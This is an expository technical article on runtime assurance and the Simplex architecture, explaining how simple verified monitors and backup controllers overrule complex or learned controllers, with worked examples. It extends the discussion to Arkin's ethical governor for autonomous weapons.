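# Runtime Assurance, Simplex Architectures and the Ethical Governor for Weapons

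## What it means for a simple monitor to overrule a complex controller

Runtime assurance is a way of running a machine whose main controller nobody can prove safe. A monitor checks the system while it operates and overrides the controller when the controller is about to break a stated safety rule. Engineers have applied the idea to road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots. The controller may be a neural network, a large body of ordinary software or a human pilot. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, in which the laws of war replace a physical limit such as a minimum altitude. How far the engineering applies to weapons depends on the monitor, its fallback and the evidence behind both.

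### The control loop

When a car is on cruise control, the car is what engineers call the plant, the thing under control. Its state is the set of numbers that describe its condition at a given moment, such as its speed and its distance from the vehicle in front. The controller reads the state from sensors, compares the speed with the driver's setting and commands more or less throttle. The car responds, the state changes, and the controller reads it again a fraction of a second later. Each command changes the state on which the next one depends, so a fault in the controller can make the car go too fast.

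Runtime assurance adds a component between the controller and the plant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes this component as a function f. It takes the present state x and the command u from the complex, unverified primary controller, and returns f(x, u), the command that reaches the plant. Its first priority is to keep the state within the safety constraints. Where those constraints allow, it should also keep f(x, u) as close as possible to u, and in normal operation the two are identical. Because f does not depend on how the primary controller computed u, a proof that f keeps the state within the constraints holds for any primary controller, including later versions of the current one.

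### Verification, validation and the billion-hour benchmark

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of the people who use it. Hobbs and colleagues phrase these as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" A cruise control that holds the set speed to within one kilometre an hour may pass verification and still fail validation because its requirements omit the car in front. Better proofs and tests will not fix an incomplete requirement, so the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

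Civil aviation sets the best-known standard for verification. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so rare that not even one is expected in the combined service lives of every aircraft of a given type. According to the review *Modelling software design diversity*, the industry usually translates this as a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, far too long to demonstrate by flying one aircraft. The review adds that safety systems which act only when something else has already gone wrong often face much more modest targets. A runtime monitor on an aircraft falls between these cases because it acts rarely, like a protection system, but may be the main reason for believing that a flight control function meets the stricter figure.

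Engineers usually verify software by human inspection, simulation and testing. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on uncrewed aircraft, Slagel, White and colleagues find all three inadequate for critical software because inspectors make mistakes and testing every case takes too long. Learned controllers add other difficulties. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) list inputs unlike anything in the training data, small malicious changes to an input that a human would not notice, and delays that vary widely because designers tune the hardware and software for average speed rather than for the worst case. Such delays matter because even a correct command can destabilise the system being controlled if it arrives late.

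Mathematical proof avoids the limits of testing, but it is difficult to apply to large, complex systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large foundation models, the general-purpose neural networks that now appear in vehicles and robots. It proposes concentrating proof on smaller components and putting a runtime monitor around the learned controller. A 2014 poster from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme had already concluded that existing methods could not certify highly complex autonomous systems to the required level.

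Some controllers cannot be verified. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital patient who presses a button on an infusion pump to receive more morphine. No one can verify the patient, but the pump and patient together must still be certifiably safe.

Runtime assurance moves the burden of proof from the primary controller to the safety mechanism that supervises it. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the mechanism is generally easier to verify than the controller because it has no performance goals to meet, and that verifying it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. They also warn that the mechanism should add to an engineer's confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

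### Simplex and the argument for a simple core

The Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Factory managers also had reason to fear such upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality and demonstrated it on a pilot line. The change needed only minor alterations to the control software, but the technician who wrote that software had left, and the last attempt to modify it had brought the whole process down. The line manager refused to let anyone try again.

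The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and take the majority output. The copies share any design errors, so voting catches a broken processor but not a mistake in the program. It also produces what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes the new versions, so the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

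They got around this by no longer requiring redundant components to produce the same output. Two components are "analytically redundant" if both meet the same requirements, even when their outputs differ. For example, an airliner's oxygen masks are a poor substitute for cabin pressure, but both keep the passengers alive. A factory can therefore run a new controller with the old one on standby, and return control to the old one if the plant leaves its permitted range. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated the technique on a system for chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

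Sha (2001), in the article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", turned this practice into a general argument. He was attacking the belief that diversity in software makes it robust. Foo, in slides on the article also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, sets out its three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last bugs cost more to remove than the first, and every budget is finite. A simple formula satisfies the first two. If C is the complexity of a program, E the effort spent on it and t the length of the mission, then its reliability, the probability that it runs without failure, is

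R = e^(−kCt/E)

where k is a constant. The finite budget then puts a price on diversity, because three teams writing three versions must share the effort that one team could have put into a single version.

Suppose the single version would survive its mission with probability 0.90. If the same effort is split among three versions, each survives with probability 0.90³, or about 0.73, and a majority vote among them raises the system's probability only to 0.82. Foo reports that the single version does better "nearly all the time", but by the same arithmetic voting is better once the single version's probability exceeds about 0.96. At 0.99, voting cuts the chance of failure from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Safety-critical software is supposed to be in that upper range, so the formula alone is not a case against diversity where it would be most useful. That case depends heavily on another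 objection Foo records, which is that the calculation assumes the versions fail independently and no method exists to ensure that they do.

The positive half of the argument is stronger. Because C is in the exponent, a backup that is much simpler than the main program is much more reliable for the same effort. An Illinois course based on Sha's slides, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives the example of a component with a mean time to failure of ten years and a backup one tenth as complex. Under the formula, the component alone has a 22 per cent chance of surviving fifteen years. Three such components with a majority vote have a 13 per cent chance. The component with its backup has an 89 per cent chance, or about 75 per cent if the two split a single budget equally. These figures assume that the switch never fails, and they count a system running on its backup as a success. Counting it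 as a success is reasonable only if someone has separated the critical requirements from the desirable ones and checked that the backup meets every critical one.

Sorting a list clearly shows how critical requirements can be separated from desirable ones. In Sha's 2008 version of the example, the output must be in order, while speed is only desirable. An engineer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks the order in one pass. If the check fails or a timer expires, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program contains, and Sha remarks that a human could take the fast program's place.

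The scheme works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. Control has no such test, because often nobody can say whether a steering command is correct. Sha's weaker test is whether the system would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. The system rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without knowing whether they are correct. Sha finds the same approach in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay in states where the secondary one could keep it stable.

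### The parts and what passes between them

The names of the components in a Simplex system vary from paper to paper, but their roles are fairly constant. The table is based on the description by Hobbs and colleagues.

| Part | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | One command | Its new state, by way of sensors |
| Primary controller | The state | The command it computes for best performance |
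| Backup controller | The state | A safe command, computed continuously |
| Monitor | The state and the primary controller's output | A signal that a safety boundary is, or is not, at risk |
| Decision logic | Both commands and the monitor's signal | The one command that goes to the plant |

In the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, the pilot is the primary controller and a preset roll and pull-up is the backup. Many designs merge the monitor and the decision logic into a single "decision module". In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this module can switch to the backup when the primary controller's actions may become unsafe, and switch back once the system is safe and stable.

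This arrangement still requires trust, mostly in the items in three rows of the table. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, a Simplex system is safe only if the backup controller and the decision module execute correctly in every control cycle, and the original design protects the plant only from faults in the primary controller. If all the parts share one computer and its operating system crashes, the backup fails too. Later designs therefore separate them. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the backup and decision module on a dedicated chip, intended to survive malicious software in the primary controller. Nesti and colleagues use a single chip but run the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines, a design they tested on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

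Separate hardware does not protect against sensor errors. Every controller and monitor in the table relies on a measurement of the state. If they share that measurement, an error in it can make the primary controller and the monitor act wrongly at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### Switch, filter and veto

A veto layer, broadly, is any component that can block or replace another component's command before it takes effect. Suppose a car's cruise control commands more throttle while a stationary truck blocks the lane ahead. In a Simplex system, the decision logic would discard the command and switch to a backup controller that brakes. A safety filter would leave the primary controller in place and change its command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe, easing the throttle at first and braking harder as the gap closed. Filters intervene more smoothly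 but require more mathematics and computing.

A pure veto blocks a command and puts nothing in its place. When it blocks the throttle command, the car coasts on towards the truck. Whether that is safe depends on the plant much more than on the quality of the veto. The interlock that keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift is moving can work this way, because closed doors are harmless. An aircraft in a dive has no such harmless state to rest in, and a veto on the pilot's commands would leave it diving. The pure veto is the simplest veto layer to build, but it suits only systems where doing nothing is an acceptable fallback after a command is blocked.

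### The ethical governor

The core of Arkin's ethical governor is a pure veto, a component that suppresses a weapon's lethal action unless encoded legal rules permit it. This is promising in one respect, because holding fire is a simple fallback and often a safe one, though not for someone the shot would have protected. It is more doubtful whether the governor's check is simpler than the decision it checks. Checking that a list is sorted takes one pass, and altitude can be read from an instrument. The governor has to determine whether legal conditions such as "this person is a combatant" are met, and it is far from obvious that this is any simpler than choosing the target. Validation also matters more here, because a governor could apply its encoded rules without error and the rules could still misstate the law. Engineers have several decades of experience with monitors that overrule pilots,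 robots and learned controllers, including cases in which the override itself caused the harm. What does that experience show about when to trust such a veto over a weapon?

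## How the monitor decides when to step in

A monitor has to intervene before the controller breaks a safety rule, because past a certain point there is usually no command that can prevent the breach. But it also shouldn't intervene too early. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022), following earlier work by Bak and colleagues, notes that safe decision logic is easy to design, since a system could simply use its backup controller all the time. The system would then lose the performance that the primary controller was installed to provide. The monitor therefore has to determine how long it can safely wait.

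### Why obeying the rules now is not enough

Safety rules for a physical system usually limit its state. Hobbs and colleagues write each rule as a function φᵢ of the state x that must not fall below zero. The states that satisfy every rule make up the constraint set:

C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. A wingman 31 metres from the lead aircraft satisfies the rule, so his state is in the constraint set, but it is not safe if he is closing so fast that no turn, climb or descent can prevent a collision.

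A safe set C_S is a part of the constraint set that the system never leaves once it is inside:

if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Control engineers call this property forward invariance. It depends on both the plant and its controller, so a state may be safe under a controller that brakes hard but unsafe under one that brakes gently. A set is control invariant if at least one controller can keep the system inside it within the physical limits of the brakes, engines or thrusters. The largest control invariant set within the constraint set is called the viability kernel. No controller can keep the system within the constraints forever if it starts outside the kernel, so the kernel is the largest set that any monitor could protect.

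### A car approaching a wall

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate these sets with a car that drives straight at a wall. The wall stands at position zero, the car's position x is negative until it gets there, and v is its speed towards the wall. The car can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². Braking that hard from speed v, it travels v²/2 metres before it stops, so it can stop in time only if v²/2 is no more than the distance left, which is −x. Doubling both sides and rearranging gives the function that defines the safe set:

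h = −2x − v² for v above 0

A car that is stationary or reversing only has to be on the correct side of the wall, so for v at or below 0 the function is h = −x. The car is safe when h is zero or more. Since the car cannot brake harder than its maximum, these safe states are also the viability kernel.

At 8 metres from the wall, h = 16 − v², and the top safe speed is 4 m/s. While the car moves forward with acceleration u, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + u). Full braking (u = −1) keeps h constant, and any other command makes it fall. A car exactly at the limit that brakes fully therefore stops just as it touches the wall.

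Suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s when a faulty primary controller starts to accelerate it at 1 m/s². Whether the car hits the wall depends on how soon the monitor reacts.

| Delay before braking | Distance to wall | Speed | h | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 m | 3.0 m/s | 7.00 | Stops 3.5 m short |
| 0.5 s | 6.38 m | 3.5 m/s | 0.50 | Stops 0.25 m short |
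| 0.6 s | 6.02 m | 3.6 m/s | −0.92 | Hits the wall at about 1 m/s |

To avoid the wall, the car must start braking within about 0.54 seconds. At 0.6 seconds it is still six metres away and has broken no rule, but a crash is already certain. Even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall 2.6 seconds later. A monitor that checked only the constraint set would not detect the problem until impact.

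### The step from one safe state to the next

Computers control the car in discrete steps, and Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this. At each step, the monitor calculates the state that the primary controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor lets the command through. If not, it substitutes the backup controller's command.

The proof that this works is by induction. The system starts in the safe set. Whenever it is in that set, the monitor either passes a command that it has correctly checked will keep the system there, or applies the backup command, which keeps the system there because the set is forward invariant under the backup controller. The next state is therefore also in the safe set, and the same reasoning applies to the step after it. The proof requires only a safe starting state, an accurate prediction one step ahead and a backup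 controller that does what the designers assumed.

With ten checks a second, the monitor of the accelerating car would pass the first five commands. The sixth would take h from 0.50 to −0.92, so the monitor would brake instead, and the car would stop a quarter of a metre from the wall. A cruder monitor that checked only the current value of h would pass the sixth command, because h would still be 0.50, and would detect the problem a tenth of a second too late.

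The cruder monitor can still work if it keeps a margin by switching to the backup controller when h ≤ ε, where ε is a small positive number. Hobbs and colleagues print this condition (their equation 23) as h ≥ ε, which would run the backup controller deep inside the safe set and give the primary controller control at the edge. Their text describes the correct behavior, and their algorithms use the correct inequality.

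The margin has to cover everything that can happen before the brakes take effect. If the car accelerates fully for a time τ, h falls by 4vτ + 2τ². With a delay of 0.1 seconds, that is 1.22 at 3 m/s, or about 0.6 metres of road, and about 4 at 10 m/s, or two metres of road. A designer who uses a single value of ε must set it for the highest speed, so the car will brake earlier than necessary at every lower speed. The predictive check also needs a margin if the brakes respond late. If they took another 0.1 seconds to act while the car kept accelerating, the monitor that braked at 0.5 seconds would also be too late.

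### Computing the safe set in advance or testing it on the move

A one-line formula describes the car's whole safe set. Hobbs and colleagues call a set explicit if engineers have worked out such a description in advance, so that the monitor only has to evaluate a function. Few real systems have so simple a formula. A common method is to look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path the system takes under its backup controller. A system that starts below some level of this quantity can never rise above it, so the states below that level form a forward invariant set.

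Sets found in this way are usually smaller than they could be. In one of the article's examples, a weight on a damped spring must keep both its position and velocity between −1 and 1, so the permitted states form a square. The ellipse proved safe using the Lyapunov function covers about 69 per cent of the square, but calculating the actual paths shows that about 94 per cent is safe under the same controller. A monitor that relied on the ellipse would intervene unnecessarily in about a quarter of the permitted states.

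An implicit method does without a description of the whole set and asks about one state at a time. The monitor simulates the recovery manoeuvre from that state and checks that the simulated path breaks no rule. A simulation has to end somewhere, however, and a path that is safe for ten seconds may lead to a collision in the eleventh. The designers therefore specify a backup set C_b, a small forward invariant set that they already know to be safe, and require the path to end in it. If φ^b(t; x) is the state that the system reaches after running the backup controller for t seconds from x, the implicit safe set is

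C_S = {x : φ^b(t; x) is in C_A for all t from 0 to T, and φ^b(T; x) is in C_b}

A finite simulation then guarantees safety for unlimited time. The induction argument still applies, because following the backup controller for one step either moves the system along a path the monitor has already checked or keeps it inside the backup set.

Engineers usually use their knowledge of the vehicle to find backup sets. A car or a helicopter can stop in a safe place, an aeroplane can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can settle into an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. For the weight on a spring, the ellipse can serve as the backup set. Every path that stays inside the square eventually enters the ellipse, so a long enough simulation recovers the safe states that the explicit method missed.

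The choice is largely about how much to compute offline and how much to simulate during operation. A larger backup set, computed offline, shortens the simulation the monitor has to run. A longer simulation reduces the offline work but gives small errors in the starting state or the model more time to grow. Hobbs and colleagues judge explicit sets practical for simple systems and expect complex ones to rely more on simulation. Simulation also works better in a changing environment, because a new obstacle means updating the simulator instead of recomputing the whole set. They classify the F-16's ground collision system as implicit, since it projects a recovery path and compares it with the terrain.

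### What the proof takes for granted

The induction proves that the modelled car never hits the wall, but the proof applies to the real car only to the extent that the model is accurate. In the second row of the table, with h at 0.50, the calculation assumes that the brakes deliver 1 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 0.9 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s from a state that the monitor had classed as safe. Any deceleration below 0.96 m/s² uses up the whole margin.

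A simulated recovery can also miss violations, because the computer calculates the path as a series of points and the real system could break a constraint between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes. Designers who need more assurance can use shorter time steps or tighten the constraints slightly.

Model error requires a bigger change. Robust methods add a disturbance w to the model and require the safe set to remain forward invariant for every value of w in a stated range W. In the car example, a designer might allow for brakes as weak as 0.8 m/s², which lowers the top safe speed at 8 metres from 4 m/s to about 3.6. The monitor is then conservative on a dry road, where it will sometimes brake a car that could have stopped comfortably, because the same limit must also be safe on a wet road. The proof still fails if the disturbance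 leaves the range, for instance on ice.

An implicit monitor that allows for disturbances has to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system might reach, rather than simulate a single path. Musau and colleagues did this in real time on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their monitor projects the effects of the primary controller's latest command over a short horizon and switches to the safety controller if the resulting set touches an obstacle or the reachable set of another car. Reachability analysis covers every case within its bounds, which no finite number of simulations can do, but the bounds still have to be right. Musau and colleagues assume that the other car holds its speed and direction throughout the forecast, which would be wrong if it swerved or braked.

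The length of the horizon matters too, because this check follows the primary controller's path and not the recovery manoeuvre. If the car in the table kept accelerating, it would reach the wall after two seconds. A forecast with a one-second horizon would first show the collision at the one-second mark, nearly half a second too late for braking to prevent it. The horizon would have to be about a second and a half. More generally, this kind of forecast gives enough warning only if its horizon is longer than the time the safety controller needs.

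Computing reachable sets is also slow and tends to overestimate their size. At every step the computer encloses a curved set of states in a simpler, slightly larger shape, and the excess accumulates (the wrapping effect). The monitor then flags dangers that do not exist. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, add that if a calculation misses its deadline, the safety check is compromised. Sets computed in advance avoid this problem, but if they are too small, the system switches to its backup too early.

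They compromise by doing the heavy computation at design time and assembling the result while the robot is running. They first certify a core region in which the backup controller's paths converge, then use reachability analysis to extend it outwards, with the core as a backup set. Dividing the states and the system's parameters into small pieces limits the wrapping effect and produces a collection of certified regions. The robot combines the ones that fit its current situation. In tests on a path-following robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 in the worst case, less than a tenth of the control period. The worst case is about 150 times the average, and it is the figure that matters because the monitor must never be late. The tests included injected faults and a learned controller on real hardware, but they covered only one kind of task.

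### When the state is only an estimate

Real monitors work from estimates that software computes from noisy sensors, not from the exact position assumed so far. Suppose the car's rangefinder may be off by up to half a metre and its speedometer by up to 0.2 m/s. When the rangefinder shows 8 metres, the wall may be only 7.5 metres away, and the highest speedometer reading at which the car is certain to be safe falls from 4 m/s to about 3.7 m/s.

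Paudel and Borquez (2026) explain in *Estimation-Aware Reachability* that a safety filter gives no guarantee if it simply trusts its estimate of the system's state, because the true state may already be outside the safe set when the filter acts. The simplest remedy is to add a fixed margin, but the estimation error changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it at one moment may be too small at the next. A margin large enough for the worst moment would rule out safe states unnecessarily wherever the estimate is accurate.

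Paudel and Borquez treat the uncertainty as part of the state. The monitor tracks both the estimate and its covariance, a matrix that describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. The method builds on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which models safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid danger while an opponent, the disturbance, tries to force it in. Paudel and Borquez also let the opponent choose surprising measurements, within bounds that depend on the current uncertainty. The worse the estimate, the larger the unsafe set. One of their test cases is a vehicle that finds its position from a beacon whose signal gets noisier with distance, so where the vehicle goes affects how well it knows where it is. In simulation, their filters nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the filter trusted the estimate, and they interfered less than equally safe filters with an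 added safety margin.

The gain requires much more computation. For a vehicle with three uncertain variables, the covariance adds six numbers to the state, and the work of solving the game on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Paudel and Borquez therefore use a neural network to approximate the solution. This puts a learned component inside a monitor that was supposed to be trusted because it was simple. Researchers have begun to develop formal assurances for such approximations. Without them, the argument for a simple core is considerably weaker here.

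The guarantee also applies only to individual moments. At any given moment, the chance that the system is in a failure state is at most δ. If δ is 1 per cent and the errors at a hundred different moments were independent, the chance of getting safely through all of them could be as low as 37 per cent. Errors in successive estimates are usually related, so the real figure may be much better, but the method does not prove that it is. Paudel and Borquez acknowledge that a guarantee for the whole journey is the stronger goal.

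In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) obtain a guarantee for a whole run of fixed length by measuring estimation errors instead of modelling them. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones. The designers perform calibration runs in which they know the true state, and record the largest estimation error in each. With 99 runs and a tolerated failure rate of 5 per cent, the bound is the 95th smallest of these values. In a new run of the same kind, the error has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying within the bound at every sampling time. A second formula bounds how far the error can grow between samples. The monitor then accepts an estimated state only if every possible true state within the bound satisfies the rules. This is equivalent to enlarging each obstacle, so a larger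 bound leaves a smaller certified safe set.

"Of the same kind" means that the new run must come from the same process as the calibration runs, including the same controller. A new primary controller may take the vehicle into places where its sensors perform worse, and the old bound would no longer apply. The method therefore loses part of the appeal of runtime assurance, which is a proof that still holds after any change of primary controller. The 95 per cent is also an average over runs, so the failures could all occur in the most difficult conditions. The bounds also assume that sensors are imprecise but working, and the error of a broken sensor, like those in several accidents, can exceed any of them.

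In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) require the bound on the state to hold whatever the primary controller does, and note that calibrating on one controller's behaviour does not achieve this. They also warn against assuming that separate 95 per cent intervals for each state variable give 95 per cent confidence in the whole state. With thirteen variables and independent errors, the chance that all the intervals are correct is only 51 per cent. To restore 95 per cent without assuming anything about how the errors relate, each interval has to be almost 50 per cent wider.

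### The limit on any monitor that cannot see everything

Better estimation reduces the trouble, but Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor can escape it completely. Consider two situations that look alike to the sensors. In one the road ahead is clear, and in the other a stationary truck stands in fog. Accelerating is safe in the first situation and unsafe in the second. The monitor can make a missed detection, a failure to intervene when intervention was needed, or a nuisance activation, an intervention when none was needed. Let α be the highest probability of a missed detection that the designers will accept with the truck there, and β the probability of a nuisance activation on the clear road. Let δ measure how well the sensors can tell the situations apart, from 0 if their readings are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

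α + β + δ ≥ 1

On the clear road, the monitor permits acceleration with probability 1 − β. When the truck is there, it permits acceleration with probability at most α. Because the monitor's decision depends only on its readings, these two probabilities can differ by at most δ, so 1 − β is at most α + δ.

If fog reduces δ to 0.1 and the designers accept one missed detection in a hundred, the monitor must refuse to accelerate at least 89 per cent of the time when the road is clear. More observation helps only if it makes the two situations easier to distinguish. If they produce identical readings, δ stays at zero however long the monitor watches. The paper is still a draft, but this result takes few enough steps that a reader can check it. It makes no assumption about the kind of system, so the same inequality applies to a monitor that must permit an attack on a combatant and forbid the same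 attack on a civilian when the two look alike.

The theorem rules out resolving the ambiguity while the system is running, but there are other ways to be safe. Designers may be able to show in advance that the dangerous situation cannot occur, for example because the road is closed to other traffic. The monitor can also restrict the car to commands that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. Wan and colleagues generalise this into a rule that the monitor should permit only commands that are safe in every state the observations have not excluded. The original Simplex design is the special case in which the monitor knows the state exactly. A better sensor excludes more states and so permits more commands, but safety still depends on the true state being among those that remain.

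When no command is safe in all of the remaining states, the system must use its fallback, which has to work whichever of those states is the true one. For the car in fog, braking to a halt is a safe fallback only if the monitor has already kept the car more than its stopping distance from the nearest place the truck could be.

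## What the override does: backup controllers, switching and blended commands

A monitor's intervention must be useful as well as timely. In the simplest designs, the monitor switches control of the machine to a backup controller. The example of the car approaching the wall shows what happens after the switch.

### One intervention, from trigger to return

The override triggers half a second after the car's faulty controller starts to accelerate, when the safety margin h has fallen to 0.50. The decision logic can replace the throttle command with full braking within the same control cycle because the backup controller always has a command ready.

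During the recovery, full braking slows the car but only holds its margin h at 0.50. Another tenth of a second of throttle at speed v would reduce h by 0.4v + 0.02, so the monitor keeps blocking the throttle until the car has slowed to about 1.2 m/s, roughly a metre from the wall.

The rule for returning control determines what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the trigger condition ends. An unlatched monitor would let one throttle command through at about 1.2 m/s and then brake again. A latched monitor keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition holds, such as a fixed delay, a particular state or a decision by a human operator. If the release condition is that the car has stopped, the car comes to rest a quarter of a metre from the wall. The F-16's ground collision system stays latched only while the terrain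 remains a threat. Early Simplex designs were much stricter. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that these designs disabled a primary controller until a person turned it back on if it issued even one unrecoverable command, meaning one that would take the system beyond the backup's ability to save it.

Returning control too readily causes chatter, a rapid alternation between the two controllers. Suppose a rule caps the car's speed at 4 m/s and the primary controller holds the throttle fully open. The monitor brakes when the car reaches 4.0 m/s. A tenth of a second later the car has slowed to 3.9 m/s, so the monitor lets the throttle command through again. The car speeds back up to 4.0 m/s and the cycle repeats, with the brakes coming on five times a second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment on board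 and make the ride unpleasant.

One remedy for rapid switching is hysteresis, a gap between the conditions for taking control and returning it. If the monitor starts braking at 4.0 m/s and continues down to 3.5, the brakes come on only once a second, but the average speed drops from 3.95 to 3.75 m/s. Other remedies replace the switch with a gradual correction.

### Why the fallback has to exist already

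The recovery works because the monitor kept an escape available at every step before the trigger. A system that looked for an escape only after detecting danger might have none left. Hobbs and colleagues call this requirement viability, meaning that the monitor may not accept any command that would later leave the system without a safe option.

Designers can achieve viability most easily with a short list of manoeuvres they have verified in advance. One automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions evaluates nine such manoeuvres. A common policy is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then fly it. This keeps the pilot in control for as long as possible but leaves no alternative if the prediction for that last manoeuvre is wrong.

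A fallback of doing nothing needs the same preparation. Phan and colleagues simulate an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Its backup controller turns the pump off. It cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so an earlier overdose can keep lowering the patient's blood sugar after the pump stops. The monitor must therefore refuse a dose while stopping the pump is still enough to keep the patient safe. Holding fire as a fallback has the same limit, because it cannot recall a shot already fired.

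### Neural Simplex: retraining the controller before it returns

A primary controller that regains control unchanged may repeat its mistake. Phan and colleagues address this in a design for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. While the backup controller runs the machine, the network continues to propose commands in "shadow mode", and a simulator works out what each would have done in the next time step. An unrecoverable command receives a large penalty, and any other command receives a score for performance. The system retrains the network on these samples throughout this period.

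Either of two rules for returning control to the network can prevent constant switching. The system can simulate the network's next commands and return control only if none would trigger another switch within a set time, or it can wait until the machine is well clear of the switching boundary. Neither rule affects safety, because the decision module still checks every command after the return. If the model used for that check is accurate, a badly retrained network reduces performance but not safety.

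Phan and colleagues tested the second rule on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among twelve round obstacles. Its backup controller brakes to a halt, turns to a random safe heading and moves off. With the published settings, when the rover is travelling at top speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It gives up control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

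The monitor switched to the backup in 456 of 10,000 runs. In those runs the backup was in control for an average of 156 time steps, or about 16 seconds, longer than an average complete run by the original network alone. The system used this time to make about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points. Retraining had cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970.

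After 20,000 updates, the average reward was lower than before retraining, and the number of timed-out runs rose from 35 to 50 before falling to 22. Still, the 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover had met, achieved more than three million further steps of ordinary training. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so these figures do not show how much the rover would improve in new surroundings.

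For the artificial pancreas, the team deliberately undertrained the network. The monitor switched to the backup controller in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested alone, the original network produced an unrecoverable command from all 1,000 starting points, while the retrained network produced none. The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each triggered retraining. The experiments also used a simplified linear model of the patient.

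Phan and colleagues also used the task of balancing an inverted pendulum to test what a network learns when it trains behind an override. In one version, a filter replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup's command, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own unrecoverable command and the penalty attached to it. They then tested the networks without the override from 1,000 starting points. The network trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command every time, after about 15 steps on average, while the network trained on its own commands always completed the full 500 steps. A controller can therefore become entirely dependent on the override if its training hides the results of its mistakes.

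### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the planner

Neural Simplex still needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and they have no direct way to construct one for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each recovery plan while the system runs. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) The program that writes the plans can then be a neural network, even one that is sometimes wrong.

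At each step, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with that command and continues with a recovery. For the car, this could be a tenth of a second of throttle, then full braking, then standing still. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is "permanently safe", meaning the system would break no rule even if it repeated the plan's last command forever. The module stores an accepted plan and carries out its first command. If a plan fails the check or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the stored plan.

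The proof of safety is again by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so a safe plan is always stored. The guarantee depends on the first plan, the model and the decision module, but not on either controller. It does not cover usefulness, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, that the primary controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real components will meet these conditions only some of the time.

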